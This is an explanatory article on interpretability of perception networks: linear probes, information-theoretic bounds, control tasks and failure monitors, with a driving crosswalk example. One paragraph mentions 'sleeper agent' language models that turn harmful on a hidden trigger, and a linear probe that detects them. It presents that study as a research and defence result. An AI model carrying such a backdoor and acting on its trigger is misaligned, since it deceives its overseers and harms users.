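# Interpretability Gaps in Black-Box Classifiers for Safety-Critical Perception

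## What are black-box classifiers, probes and concepts in machine perception?

Machine perception is the automatic conversion of sensor data into a description of the surroundings, which might include a car ahead, the edge of a lane or a person on the kerb. Automated vehicles depend on it, as do programs that analyse medical scans or detect hazards on construction sites. Neural networks now do much of this work. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs match a collection of examples. Training is supervised if people have supplied the right answer for every example, and a network trained this way to sort inputs into categories is a supervised classifier. A detector also gives the position of each object it classifies.

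Engineers often describe these networks as black boxes. They can inspect every number inside one, but this helps them very little because the numbers are unlabeled. A common remedy is to train a much smaller classifier on these numbers to find out whether they contain information about, for example, a pedestrian or an error the network is making. These classifiers often succeed, but how much their success explains about the network is disputed.

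Suppose a detector must report a pedestrian at a crosswalk at night. An engineer trains a small classifier on the detector's internal numbers, and the classifier picks out the images with a pedestrian almost without error. The detector might still be responding to the painted crosswalk or the street lamp above it, rather than to the person, if crosswalks and lamps usually accompanied pedestrians in its training images. The classifier's accuracy could be equally high in any of these cases.

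### From sensor data to detections

A camera image reaches the network as a grid of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear step and passes the new numbers on. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) lists the grid sizes for ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier. The input is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or about 150,000 numbers. Partway through the network, the grid has 28 by 28 positions with 512 numbers at each, and by the last block it has 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 numbers at each.

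These intermediate numbers are the network's activations. The network computes them afresh for each image, using weights that stay fixed after training. The final layers turn the activations into the output, which for a detector is typically a list of boxes, each with a category and a confidence score.

Vehicles often carry lidar and radar as well as cameras. Lidar measures the distance to nearby surfaces with laser light, and radar does something similar with radio waves. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the sensor fusion encoder, a component of the company's driving system that combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, the encoder breaks the scene into dozens of separate objects, such as vehicles, pedestrians, traffic cones and fire hydrants.

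The encoder also produces what Waymo calls rich embeddings, learned lists of numbers that later parts of the system take as input along with the list of objects. A person or a checking program can inspect the list of objects, and Waymo says this structured output makes it possible to validate the system's correctness and safety while it runs. The embeddings can't be checked in this way because nobody has named what their numbers represent, yet they also feed into the driving decisions.

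### Why the weights do not explain the model

Older AI systems were easier to interpret. In *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) contrast neural networks with the expert systems of earlier decades, which used explicit logical symbols and could often show their chain of reasoning. A neural network has millions of learned parameters instead. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. The engineers of the crosswalk detector chose its layers and training images but never wrote down what a pedestrian looks like. No single weight contains that information either, because the effect of each weight depends on all the others.

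Individual neurons, the units that each produce one activation, are sometimes easier to interpret than weights. Barez and colleagues describe the ideal case as a neuron that is strongly active for "blue", close to zero otherwise, and able to push the output towards or away from blue things when someone changes its value. Researchers looking for such neurons found that many are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several unrelated things. Suppose a neuron in the crosswalk detector is highly active on most images with pedestrians, but also on images of shop awnings and wet tarmac. We could then infer very little about any one image from its activity alone. The information about pedestrians may be spread over a combination of many neurons, so researchers have turned from single neurons to the whole list of activations.

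"Black box" has two senses in this literature that are easily confused. A tester can treat any model as a black box, even an interpretable one, by looking only at its inputs and outputs. Kuznietsov and colleagues use the term for a network whose workings are opaque even to someone who has all of its numbers. The crosswalk detector is a black box in this second sense, although the engineer has full access to its activations, which she needs to train a classifier on them.

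### The perception model and the classifier trained on it

In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) calls the original model *f* and the classifier later trained on its activations *g*. His examples come from language processing, but the scheme applies unchanged to images. The model *f* takes an input *x*, here a camera image, and computes an output, here a list of detections. At layer *l* it produces activations *f*ₗ(*x*). The classifier *g* takes only those activations as input and predicts some property *z*.

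The detector *f* learned from images in which people had marked the objects, while the probe *g* learns from activations paired with values of *z*. *f* stays frozen while *g* trains. As Belinkov observes, the probe's accuracy therefore depends on *g* and both datasets as well as on the detector.

*g* is a probe if *z* is a property of the scene, such as whether a pedestrian is present, and a failure monitor if *z* is whether the model's current output is wrong. Both can use the same activations and the same kind of classifier, and they differ only in their labels.

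Labelling data for a monitor requires deciding what counts as an error. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, built monitors for LaneSegNet, a network that maps the surrounding lanes from seven cameras. For each frame, they kept the predicted lanes within 25 metres of the vehicle that had a confidence of at least 0.30, matched them with the true lanes, and measured the average gap between the matched curves. They labelled a frame a failure if the gap exceeded half a metre, then trained a small network to predict that label from LaneSegNet's activations. Some of these activations represent the camera images, and others represent a bird's-eye view of the road that LaneSegNet computes from the images before producing its map. Earlier work on object detectors, which Advani and colleagues review, used the same method but defined a failure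 as a frame whose detection score fell below a threshold.

The usual measure of such a monitor is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the monitor gives a random failure a higher risk score than a random success. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The LaneSegNet monitor reached 0.780, so it scored the bad frame higher in about 78 per cent of such pairs. AUROC measures only ranking, so someone still has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. At the threshold that Advani and colleagues fixed in advance, this monitor flagged 32.3 per cent of all frames.

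Most of the argument about black-box classifiers in perception concerns *g*, the probe or monitor, and what it leaves unexplained about *f*. A monitor can rank frames well even when its engineers don't know what is wrong with the bad ones.

### The linear probe

The simplest probe, and the one that researchers use most, is linear. For a yes-or-no property it computes

*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

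Here **h** is the list of activations from one layer for one image, and **w** is a list of learned weights, one for each activation. The dot product **w** · **h** multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The bias *b* shifts the total up or down. The sigmoid function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) then converts the total to a number *p* between 0 and 1, the predicted probability that the property is present.

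Suppose, for example, that there are three activations, **h** = (2, −1, 0.5), with weights **w** = (1, 0.5, −2) and bias *b* = 0.5. The dot product is 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, adding the bias gives 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the probe gives a 73 per cent chance that a pedestrian is present. A total of zero would give 50 per cent. If each image is a point in the space of activations, the points where the total is zero form a flat surface, and training a linear probe means looking for the surface that best separates images with pedestrians from images without.

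Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes for image networks under that name. According to Belinkov, language researchers had tried much the same thing on word representations a year earlier. The 2016 paper gives the formula for many categories, softmax(*W***h** + **b**), which has one row of weights per category. With two categories it reduces to the sigmoid above, with **w** as the difference between the two rows. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network at once. The comparison holds because training a probe never alters the network's weights. Fitting a linear classifier is also a convex problem, so the training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

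Probes are kept linear because the last step of an ordinary image classifier is also linear, so whatever a linear probe can read is already in a form that such a step could use. A more elaborate classifier could extract more, including information that is not yet in that form. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between having information and having it in a convenient form with a photograph of a lion. Printing the image file as hexadecimal digits loses no information, but nobody reading the digits would recognise the lion quickly enough to escape.

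Later layers of a network cannot contain more information about the input than earlier ones, since they are computed from the earlier layers' output. Yet when the two authors trained probes at successive depths of ResNet-50 to predict the image's category, the error fell from 0.99 on the raw pixels to 0.31 at the last block. A probe's score therefore measures how accessible the information is at that point in the network.

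In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) made a pedestrian probe for networks that take an image and a question and answer in words. These networks are not detectors, but the procedure would be much the same for one. They used a driving simulator to produce images that were identical except for whether a pedestrian was present, at distances from 5 to 50 metres. For each distance, they had 500 images with a pedestrian and 500 without. They trained the probe on 400 of each kind, used 50 for tuning, and kept 50 from a different simulated town for the final test.

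The networks produce one list of activations for each image patch. Storing all of these for every layer would have taken too much space, so the researchers averaged over the patches, rescaled the averages to a common spread and fitted linear probes. From the middle-to-late layers of the image-processing part onwards, the probes detected the presence of a pedestrian almost perfectly. The pedestrian images included no night scenes, so this result may not apply to the crosswalk detector.

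### Concepts, and what it means to encode, use or track one

Barez and colleagues define a concept broadly, as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across different contexts, though people may have no word for it. For a safety engineer, it is more practical to define a concept narrowly, as a property of the scene that a person can name and check, such as "pedestrian present" or "facing left". Probes require the narrow definition because someone has to label the examples. Concept bottleneck models also require it because they first predict named concepts and then compute their output from them. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of learned features, don't start with a list of named concepts.

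A concept is encoded in a model if a stated kind of probe can read it from the activations. Averaging the activations over all patches of an image discards information about where things are, so a probe on the average might fail to tell whether a pedestrian is walking left or right, even when the layout of the patches would show it. Theodoridis and colleagues therefore also averaged the left and right parts of the image separately when they probed for spatial concepts. A claim that a model encodes orientation is incomplete unless it specifies the layer, how the activations were summarized and the type of probe.

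An encoded concept is used if changing it inside the model changes the output. For example, if the engineer removes only the pedestrian concept from the detector's activations and the detection disappears, the detector was using that concept. Probe accuracy can't show whether a concept is used, because a network can encode information that its later layers never use. A concept that a model both encodes and uses is a tracked concept. Barez and colleagues similarly require a "feature" to be both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it.

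### The pedestrian at the crosswalk

The crosswalk detector can now be described more exactly. The concept "pedestrian present" is encoded, for a linear probe on one layer. Whether the detector uses it is unknown. Three simple hypotheses about what the detector responds to would lead to different behaviour in different night scenes:

| Night scene | Responds to the person | Responds to the crosswalk | Responds to the lighting |
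|---|---|---|---|
| Person on a lit crosswalk | Correct report | Correct report | Correct report |
| Empty, unlit road without a crosswalk | Correctly no report | Correctly no report | Correctly no report |
| Empty, lit crosswalk | Correctly no report | False alarm | False alarm |
| Person under a lamp, no crosswalk | Correct report | Miss | Correct report |
| Person in the dark, no crosswalk | Correct report | Miss | Miss |

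If the test images come mostly from the top two rows, the detector will score well under every hypothesis. So will the probe, which may itself have picked up on the stripes or the lamp. A real detector would probably respond to some mixture of the three. A shortcut is a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but not in general. The dangerous rows are those with a shortcut but no person, or a person but no shortcut.

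On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle of Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the crash happened at 9:58 p.m. on a road lit by street lamps, at a spot with no crosswalk. The automated system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her first as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and as a bicyclist. It kept tracking her but never predicted her path correctly.

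Fortune (2019) quoted a finding from the investigation that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." This was the designers' choice, not evidence that the network had learned a shortcut, and investigators could establish it from the system's design. If the network had learned the same link between pedestrians and crosswalks from its training images, the link would have been somewhere in its weights and not recorded in the design.

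## What does it prove when a classifier can read something from a model's activations?

If an engineer trains a pedestrian probe on the crosswalk detector's activations and it scores 95 per cent, that is evidence that the activations carry information about pedestrians. Information theory gives an exact way to state how much. Most mistakes in interpreting probes come from inferring more than this from the score.

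### A lower bound on the information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a label *Z* is

H(*Z*) = −Σ p(*z*) log₂ p(*z*)

where p(*z*) is the share of frames with the value *z*. If half of the frames contain a pedestrian, the entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. If only one frame in ten contains a pedestrian, it is 0.47 bits, since anyone who always guesses "no pedestrian" is already right nine times out of ten.

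The mutual information between the label and the activations **h** is the amount by which knowing **h** reduces this uncertainty:

I(*Z*; **h**) = H(*Z*) − H(*Z* | **h**)

The last term is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activations and draws the best possible conclusions from them. Nobody can calculate it directly, because it depends on the true probabilities p(*z* | **h**). A probe estimates these probabilities as q(*z* | **h**). Its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q over the frames, where q is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. A probe that gave the correct label a probability of 0.81 on every frame would have a cross-entropy of 0.3 bits. Confident mistakes raise the average sharply, because if the probe gave the correct label a probability of only 0.01, −log₂ q for that frame is 6.6 bits.

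Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, split the cross-entropy into two parts:

cross-entropy = H(*Z* | **h**) + average KL(p ‖ q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so the cross-entropy can't be smaller than H(*Z* | **h**). Putting the cross-entropy in its place therefore gives a lower bound:

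I(*Z*; **h**) ≥ H(*Z*) − cross-entropy

If a yes-or-no label is balanced and the probe's cross-entropy is 0.3 bits, the activations carry at least 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 bits of information about the label. They may carry more, and any difference is exactly the KL term, which measures the probe's own error.

Accuracy alone does not determine this bound. Suppose two probes are each right on 90 per cent of a balanced set of frames. If one always gives its answer a probability of 0.9, its cross-entropy is 0.47 bits and the bound is 0.53 bits. If the other always gives its answer a probability of 0.999, its mistakes raise the cross-entropy to almost 1 bit and the bound falls to 0.002 bits. The activations might be identical in both cases. Researchers who want a useful bound therefore calibrate the probe first, rescaling its probabilities to match how often it is right. They also measure the cross-entropy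 on frames that the probe did not train on, and if there are few such frames, the estimate of the bound is rough.

### What a robot could tell about hot wax

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) used this bound to test whether a robot's model contained the information that a safety rule required. A latent world model is a network that turns sensor data into a list of numbers and predicts how a given robot action will change them. In one task, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax below 72°C. In another, it had to tilt an opaque bottle that might contain rice without spilling any.

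For each sensor, the researchers trained a linear probe on the encoded readings to predict whether the robot was breaking the rule at that moment. They calibrated the probe, calculated the bound and divided it by the label's entropy, so that 1 would mean no remaining uncertainty about the label. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on safe frames and on unsafe frames.

| Task and sensor | Bound as a share of label entropy | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
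|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour camera | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.626 |
| Wax, infrared camera | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.983 |
| Rice, colour camera | 0.962 | 0.994 | 0.988 |
| Rice, touch sensor | 0.221 | 0.838 | 0.687 |

On the wax task, the bound was much less favourable to the colour camera than its accuracy of 87 per cent, and the robot's behaviour was consistent with the bound. Kim and colleagues gave the arm a safety filter, a controller that overrides the planned action when it predicts a violation. The arm failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials when the filter relied on the colour camera alone, but lifted it every time when the filter had both cameras.

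Still, 0.221 is a lower bound, so the encoded colour images may have contained more information about the temperature. The wax probe also had only 40 recordings, four of them for evaluation. A further experiment weakens the link between the bound and behaviour. The researchers trained another world model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared images as well. Its bound was even lower, at 0.15, but its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with both cameras. Apparently it had learned that lifting the pan helps but couldn't detect how close the wax was to overheating.

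The rice task shows how narrowly a probe's result applies. The label was whether more than five grains had visibly spilled, which a colour camera can capture, but it can't capture what is inside the bottle. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only world model predicted a spill probability below 0.2 for more than half of the action sequences that then caused a spill. Its activations held nearly all the available information about whether rice had already spilled, but much less about whether it was about to.

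### Why a powerful probe may do the work itself

Later layers can't contain more information than earlier ones, and the same holds for any layer and the image *x*: anyone who has the image could run the network on it and draw every conclusion that the activations allow. This is the data-processing inequality:

I(*Z*; **h**) ≤ I(*Z*; *x*)

The low bound for hot wax could have arisen because the camera did not capture the temperature, the encoder discarded it, or the linear probe failed to extract it.

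The inequality limits what probing can reveal about a network. A layer that scrambles the pixels without losing information holds exactly as much information about pedestrians, umbrellas, licence plates and the weather as the image does. Pimentel and colleagues argue that language models preserve information in this way, because two different sentences almost never produce identical activations, so a sentence could in principle be recovered from its activations. An image network that shrinks and averages its grids may lose more, but knowing that information survives reveals little about what the network has done with it.

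*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) describes a risk: if the activations lose no information about the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task. In the extreme case, the engineer could treat the pixels themselves as the activations and train a large neural network on them as the probe. The probe would find pedestrians very well because it would have become a pedestrian detector itself, so she could learn nothing about the original detector from the probe's accuracy. A less extreme version occurs in practice. Belinkov reports that probes can decode a good deal even from networks with random weights, and that several researchers therefore use such networks as a baseline.

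Pimentel and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same mathematics. If probing means estimating mutual information, then the best probe is the most accurate one, however complex, because it has the smallest KL term and gives the tightest bound. They regard the choice between "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned it" as a false dichotomy. Their own safeguard is a control function, which strips the activations down to something simpler. They then measure the gain, the extra information in the full activations:

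gain = I(*Z*; **h**) − I(*Z*; c(**h**))

The experiments estimated how much more the activations of BERT, a language model, reveal about grammar than each word's identity alone, without its context. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, the activations gave a higher estimate in only five of the eleven languages tested. For grammatical relations between words, the gain was positive in every language analysed, but at most 12 per cent. Even a probe that identified parts of speech with excellent accuracy would mostly have been exploiting the fact that few words are ambiguous.

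The two camps measure different things. Pimentel and colleagues are right that a weak probe only gives a worse estimate of the total amount of information. But a safety engineer cares more about how accessible the information is to the detector's remaining layers, and a limited probe is a better measure of that. It is still imperfect because those layers aren't all linear and may extract things that a linear probe misses.

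### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to test how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own learning rather than from the activations. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the list of activations that ELMo, a language model, computes for it. They also built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same 45 categories. If "dog" was given the tag for a past-tense verb, it kept that tag wherever it occurred. Since the tags were unrelated to grammar, a probe could only predict them by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

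| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are practically tied on the real task, but the probe with 1,000 hidden units did nearly as well on meaningless tags, so much of its 97.3 per cent accuracy could come from memorising words. Reducing it to 10 units barely lowered its accuracy on the real task and made it far more selective. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and is the usual way of restraining such probes, did not reliably help. The layers also ranked differently on accuracy and selectivity. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

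Camera frames are not made up of words, and Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to extend control tasks beyond single words. One possible template is *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of language models that reason in steps. Its probes predicted whether an intermediate state would succeed when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by recognising the position alone. The study therefore used two controls. One gave all states at a position the same random label. The other shuffled the real labels among the states at each position, which preserved the position's success rate but removed the link between labels and individual states. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for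 another.

An engineer could treat street corners as the positions. If she shuffles the pedestrian labels among frames from the same corner, the corner keeps its share of pedestrian labels. A probe that does better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones must then be detecting differences between frames from the same corner. The crosswalk's painted stripes can't help it do that, because they appear in all of those frames. Testing on unfamiliar places, as Theodoridis and colleagues did with their second simulated town, is a simpler way to guard against a probe that has memorised corners, but it doesn't guard against one that relies on crosswalks, since the new town probably has those too.

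How much a control task proves depends on what there is to memorise. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained its control probes on labels shuffled across whole sequences. When the task was to track whether a count was odd or even, the real probes reached at least 99.97 per cent accuracy, and the control probes stayed within 0.2 points of the 50 per cent baseline. This is some evidence against leaks between training and test data. But the shuffled labels follow almost no rule that would carry over to new sequences, so the result is weaker evidence about the probe's capacity to memorise than a test with Hewitt and Liang's fixed tags would be.

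Low selectivity can also be interpreted in more than one way. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the language model for the answer, and it scored 74.48 per cent on random tags. It had the worst selectivity of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests contradicted this ranking. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on a random task, when the activations may themselves contain what the task needs. Selectivity is also noisier than accuracy because it is the difference between two measured scores. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows that its bound on the worst-case error doubles when a control task is included.

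Voita and Titov proposed another measure in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations, and the sender has to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends the first few labels without a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels, use it to compress the next batch, retrain it on everything sent so far, and continue. If the activations are organised around the property, the probe becomes accurate after a few examples and the total message is short. If the probe has to memorise the labels, the message is long, even if the probe's final accuracy is high. In another version of the method, which counts the size of the probe, random labels required a probe several times larger than real labels did.

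These measures overlap more than one would expect from their inventors' disagreements. Zhu and Rudzicz found in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) that control tasks and control functions are equivalent, in theory and in experiments, as long as the control is random. For perception, it is probably most practical to start with a linear probe, add a control that suits the data, and be suspicious of anything that only a large probe can find.

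### Why a failed probe is weak evidence of absence

The information bound is a lower bound. A high value proves that the activations contain information about the label, but a value of zero is compatible with any amount of it. Suppose two activations are each 0 or 1, all four combinations are equally common, and a pedestrian is present exactly when the two differ. The activations then determine the label completely, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A linear probe can't represent this relationship, so it does best by predicting a probability of 50 per cent on every frame, which gives a cross-entropy of 1 bit and a bound of zero. A probe with a small hidden layer could read the label perfectly.

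The information a probe misses may also sit in another layer, or in the layout of the image patches, which is lost if the engineer averages them before training the probe. Braun (2026) notes in *Excess Separability* that a negative result shows only that the property isn't linearly decodable at the chosen extraction point. Barez and colleagues likewise list inferring "not encoded" from low accuracy as an inappropriate use of probing.

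Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, suggest that a negative result can mean more than a positive one. If a layer contained no information about pedestrians, nothing downstream could get that information from it, whereas finding the information doesn't show that the classifier uses it. But one failed probe isn't enough to establish absence. An engineer would want several kinds of probe to fail, at several layers, with enough data, and preferably to see the same probes succeed on a property she knows is there.

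### What did the probe read?

Even when a linear probe is selective and scores high, the result does not show what information the probe read, whether the model uses that information, or what else the model uses.

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, and the name of the label does not constrain it. Imagine 100 frames in which pedestrians and crosswalks agree 90 per cent of the time:

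| | Pedestrian | No pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | 45 | 5 |
| No crosswalk | 5 | 45 |

A probe that reads only the crosswalk, and answers "pedestrian" whenever there is one, is right on 90 frames. If it gives its answers a probability of 0.9, its results also prove that the activations carry at least 0.53 bits about pedestrians. This is true because crosswalks are informative about pedestrians in these frames, but it isn't what the engineer had in mind.

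Testing only on crosswalk frames is not enough to expose the problem, because 45 of those 50 frames contain a pedestrian and the probe still scores 90 per cent. She also has to balance the pedestrians, for example by using 50 crosswalk frames with a pedestrian and 50 without. The probe answers "pedestrian" for all of them, so its score falls to 50 per cent. Its cross-entropy rises to 1.74 bits, which exceeds the label's entropy of 1 bit, so the bound is negative and proves nothing. She can get such frames from paired simulator images like those of Theodoridis and colleagues.

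Similar confusions have misled researchers. Braun reviews attempts to probe a language model's activations to detect whether it saw certain texts in training. The seen and unseen texts often came from different dates, so they differed in topic and style, and other researchers found that a classifier with no access to the model could tell them apart. On models whose seen and unseen texts came from the same dataset, one such probe scored an AUROC of 0.540 for texts seen once and 0.519 for texts seen twice, barely better than chance.

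Braun's remedy is to subtract what surface differences alone would explain. In perception, this would mean training a comparison classifier on the crosswalk and the lighting, then measuring how much better the probe performs. But the correction is itself uncertain. When Braun re-estimated it on different splits of the data, it varied so much that the p-value of his one apparently significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745, and the result was no longer significant.

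### Does the model use what the probe read?

Suppose now that there is no doubt about what the probe read. A toy detector has two activations, each 0 or 1: *h*₁ is evidence of a pedestrian and *h*₂ is darkness. It reports a pedestrian with the score

σ(4*h*₁ − 2)

An engineer trains a darkness probe on the two activations, which arrives at σ(10*h*₂ − 5).

| Pedestrian evidence *h*₁ | Darkness *h*₂ | Detector's score | Darkness probe |
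|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.99 |

The probe classifies every frame correctly. If half of the frames are dark, this shows that the activations carry at least 0.99 bits about darkness, out of a maximum of 1. The probe is linear, with two weights and a bias, so a control task would show that it has little capacity to memorise. But the detector does not use darkness at all. Its formula does not include *h*₂, so flipping *h*₂ leaves every score unchanged.

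The detector may still perform worse at night, because in a real network darkness could make the pedestrian evidence itself less reliable in an earlier layer. The probe on *h*₂ can't show whether this happens either.

Why would a network keep information it doesn't use? Ravichander and colleagues investigated this with a task simple enough for them to know exactly what it required. A small recurrent network received two strings made up of the letters a, b and c, up to 30 letters long, and had to decide whether they began with the same letter. Each began with a or b. The researchers added the letter c at a random later position, according to one of four schemes:

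- Noise: c appeared in a random half of the strings.
- Uncorrelated: c appeared in the first string of a pair whenever that string began with a, which by itself said nothing about the answer.
- Partial: c appeared in any string that began with a, so it gave away part of the answer.
- Full: c appeared in both strings whenever they matched, so it gave away the whole answer.

After training, a probe could detect whether a string contained a c considerably better than chance under all four schemes. The noise scheme matters most, because there the letter was unrelated to the task and tracking it would not help the network solve it. Networks with fewer units solved the main task about as well but gave lower probing scores, so spare capacity seems to be part of the explanation. Larger probes did not necessarily score higher.

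The same researchers found the effect in ordinary English. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense pairs, so tense could never help with the answer. Probes then read tense from one of these networks with 82.8 per cent accuracy, where chance was 50. They reached 82.9 per cent on a network trained on the same amount of mixed-tense text. The probe's training and test sets shared no target words, so memorising words cannot explain the result.

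Most of this information had come from word vectors trained beforehand on another task. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, the two figures dropped to 63.1 and 63.8 per cent. The tense experiment is less clean than the letter experiment, because the rules that selected past-tense sentences agreed with the standard tense labels only 89 per cent of the time. Still, the same problem can arise in perception, where engineers often start from a network already trained on other images. A probe on the finished detector may be reading information learned during that earlier training.

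Both experiments show that a network can encode information without using it, so reading information from a model's activations does not prove that the model uses it. The experiments used small language networks and do not show how often this happens in a modern detector. Belinkov's review cites some intervention studies in which the model used what the probe had found and others in which it did not.

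A classifier that reads a model's activations can be useful without proof that the model itself uses the information. Barez and colleagues give the example of "sleeper agents", language models trained to switch to harmful behaviour when a hidden trigger appears. A linear probe detected the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99. An alarm of this kind, like a failure monitor in a vehicle, only requires the information to be present and to stay linked with the danger. The same score does not explain why the model turns harmful.

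### What else does the model use?

Belinkov points out that a probe requires someone to choose the property in advance. Nothing in the resulting score concerns the properties that nobody chose. Give the toy detector a third activation, *h*₃, for a street lamp, and change its score to

σ(4*h*₁ + 4*h*₃ − 2)

On an unlit road, this detector gives the same scores as before, 0.12 without pedestrian evidence and 0.88 with it. An engineer who changed *h*₁ under these conditions would correctly conclude that the detector uses the pedestrian concept. But the score is also 0.88 under a street lamp with nobody in sight. A pedestrian probe that reads *h*₁ would be equally accurate on both versions of the detector, and the engineer would have no reason to train a probe for street lamps unless she already suspected that they affected the score.

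## How well do classifiers predict perception failures, and do they need the model's internals?

A failure monitor's label is whether the output was wrong, so unlike a probe, it isn't limited to weaknesses the engineer already suspects. Published monitors predict failures fairly well, but they may not need the model's activations. In a recent audit, monitors that used only the system's visible state and outputs did at least as well as those that used activations.

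### Building a failure monitor

In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) built monitors for two object detectors in a way typical of the field. They trained both detectors on driving images, froze them, and ran them on images not used in training. They then compared the detected boxes with hand-drawn ones by intersection over union, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. They required a score of at least 0.5 for a match. A box of the right size scores exactly 0.5 if it sits a third of its width too far to one side. They labelled a frame a failure if any vehicle or person in it had no matching detection.

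A monitor should be trained on images that are new to the detector, because a network usually makes few mistakes on its own training images. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) used an image classifier that got only 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong, too few for a monitor to learn much from.

The monitor's input is a summary of the detector's activations. Both detectors contain a ResNet-50, and Keser and Knoll averaged the output of its last block over all grid positions to get 2,048 numbers per frame. They did the same for three earlier blocks and trained a small network to predict the failure label from all four lists. They weighted the failures to offset any imbalance, so if one frame in five was a failure, each failure counted four times as much as a good frame. They tested the monitor on images that were new to both it and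 the detector.

A monitor learns to predict only the kind of failure that its label describes. Keser and Knoll avoided labels based on average detection scores, since a detector can score well on average and still miss a person. Advani and colleagues built a lane monitor for LaneSegNet, but its label is the average error of the lanes that LaneSegNet matched to real ones, so it leaves out any lane that the network missed altogether.

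The last step is to choose the score threshold that triggers an alarm, and a monitor with a higher AUROC can still miss more failures at the chosen threshold. On the KITTI driving dataset with the detector DETR, Keser and Knoll's monitor reached an AUROC of 0.912, against 0.891 for a simpler monitor that used only the last block. At the thresholds chosen for the comparison, Keser and Knoll's missed 21 per cent of the failures and the simpler monitor missed 6 per cent.

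Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, studied how to tune the thresholds of 24 monitors for image classifiers. They exposed each classifier to nine disturbances, including blur, unfamiliar categories of object and images altered on purpose to cause mistakes. Thresholds worked best when the researchers tuned them on examples of the same disturbance the classifier would face. Tuning on the other eight disturbances worked less well, and the researchers recommend using only ordinary images when the disturbance is unknown. Safety engineers are usually in this situation, because they would probably have already added examples of a known disturbance to the detector's training data.

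### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Novelty detection needs no failure labels, so an engineer can use it before seeing any failures. She describes the activations that the training images produce, then measures how unusual each new frame's activations are. One method takes the distance to the activations of the fifth-nearest training image. Another fits a probability distribution to the training activations and uses −log p(**h**) as the score, so that improbable activations score high. Novelty detection only helps if the model is more likely to be wrong on unfamiliar frames.

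Guérin and colleagues tested how many of a classifier's errors a perfect novelty detector would catch. They mixed ordinary test images with images from elsewhere, and simulated the detector using their knowledge of which were which. In one set of tests, the unfamiliar images showed categories that the classifier had never learned, so it was certain to get them wrong. Even then, the detector missed more than 7 per cent of all errors in most of the tests, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. The detector did worse on images altered by blur, brightness changes or deliberate attacks.

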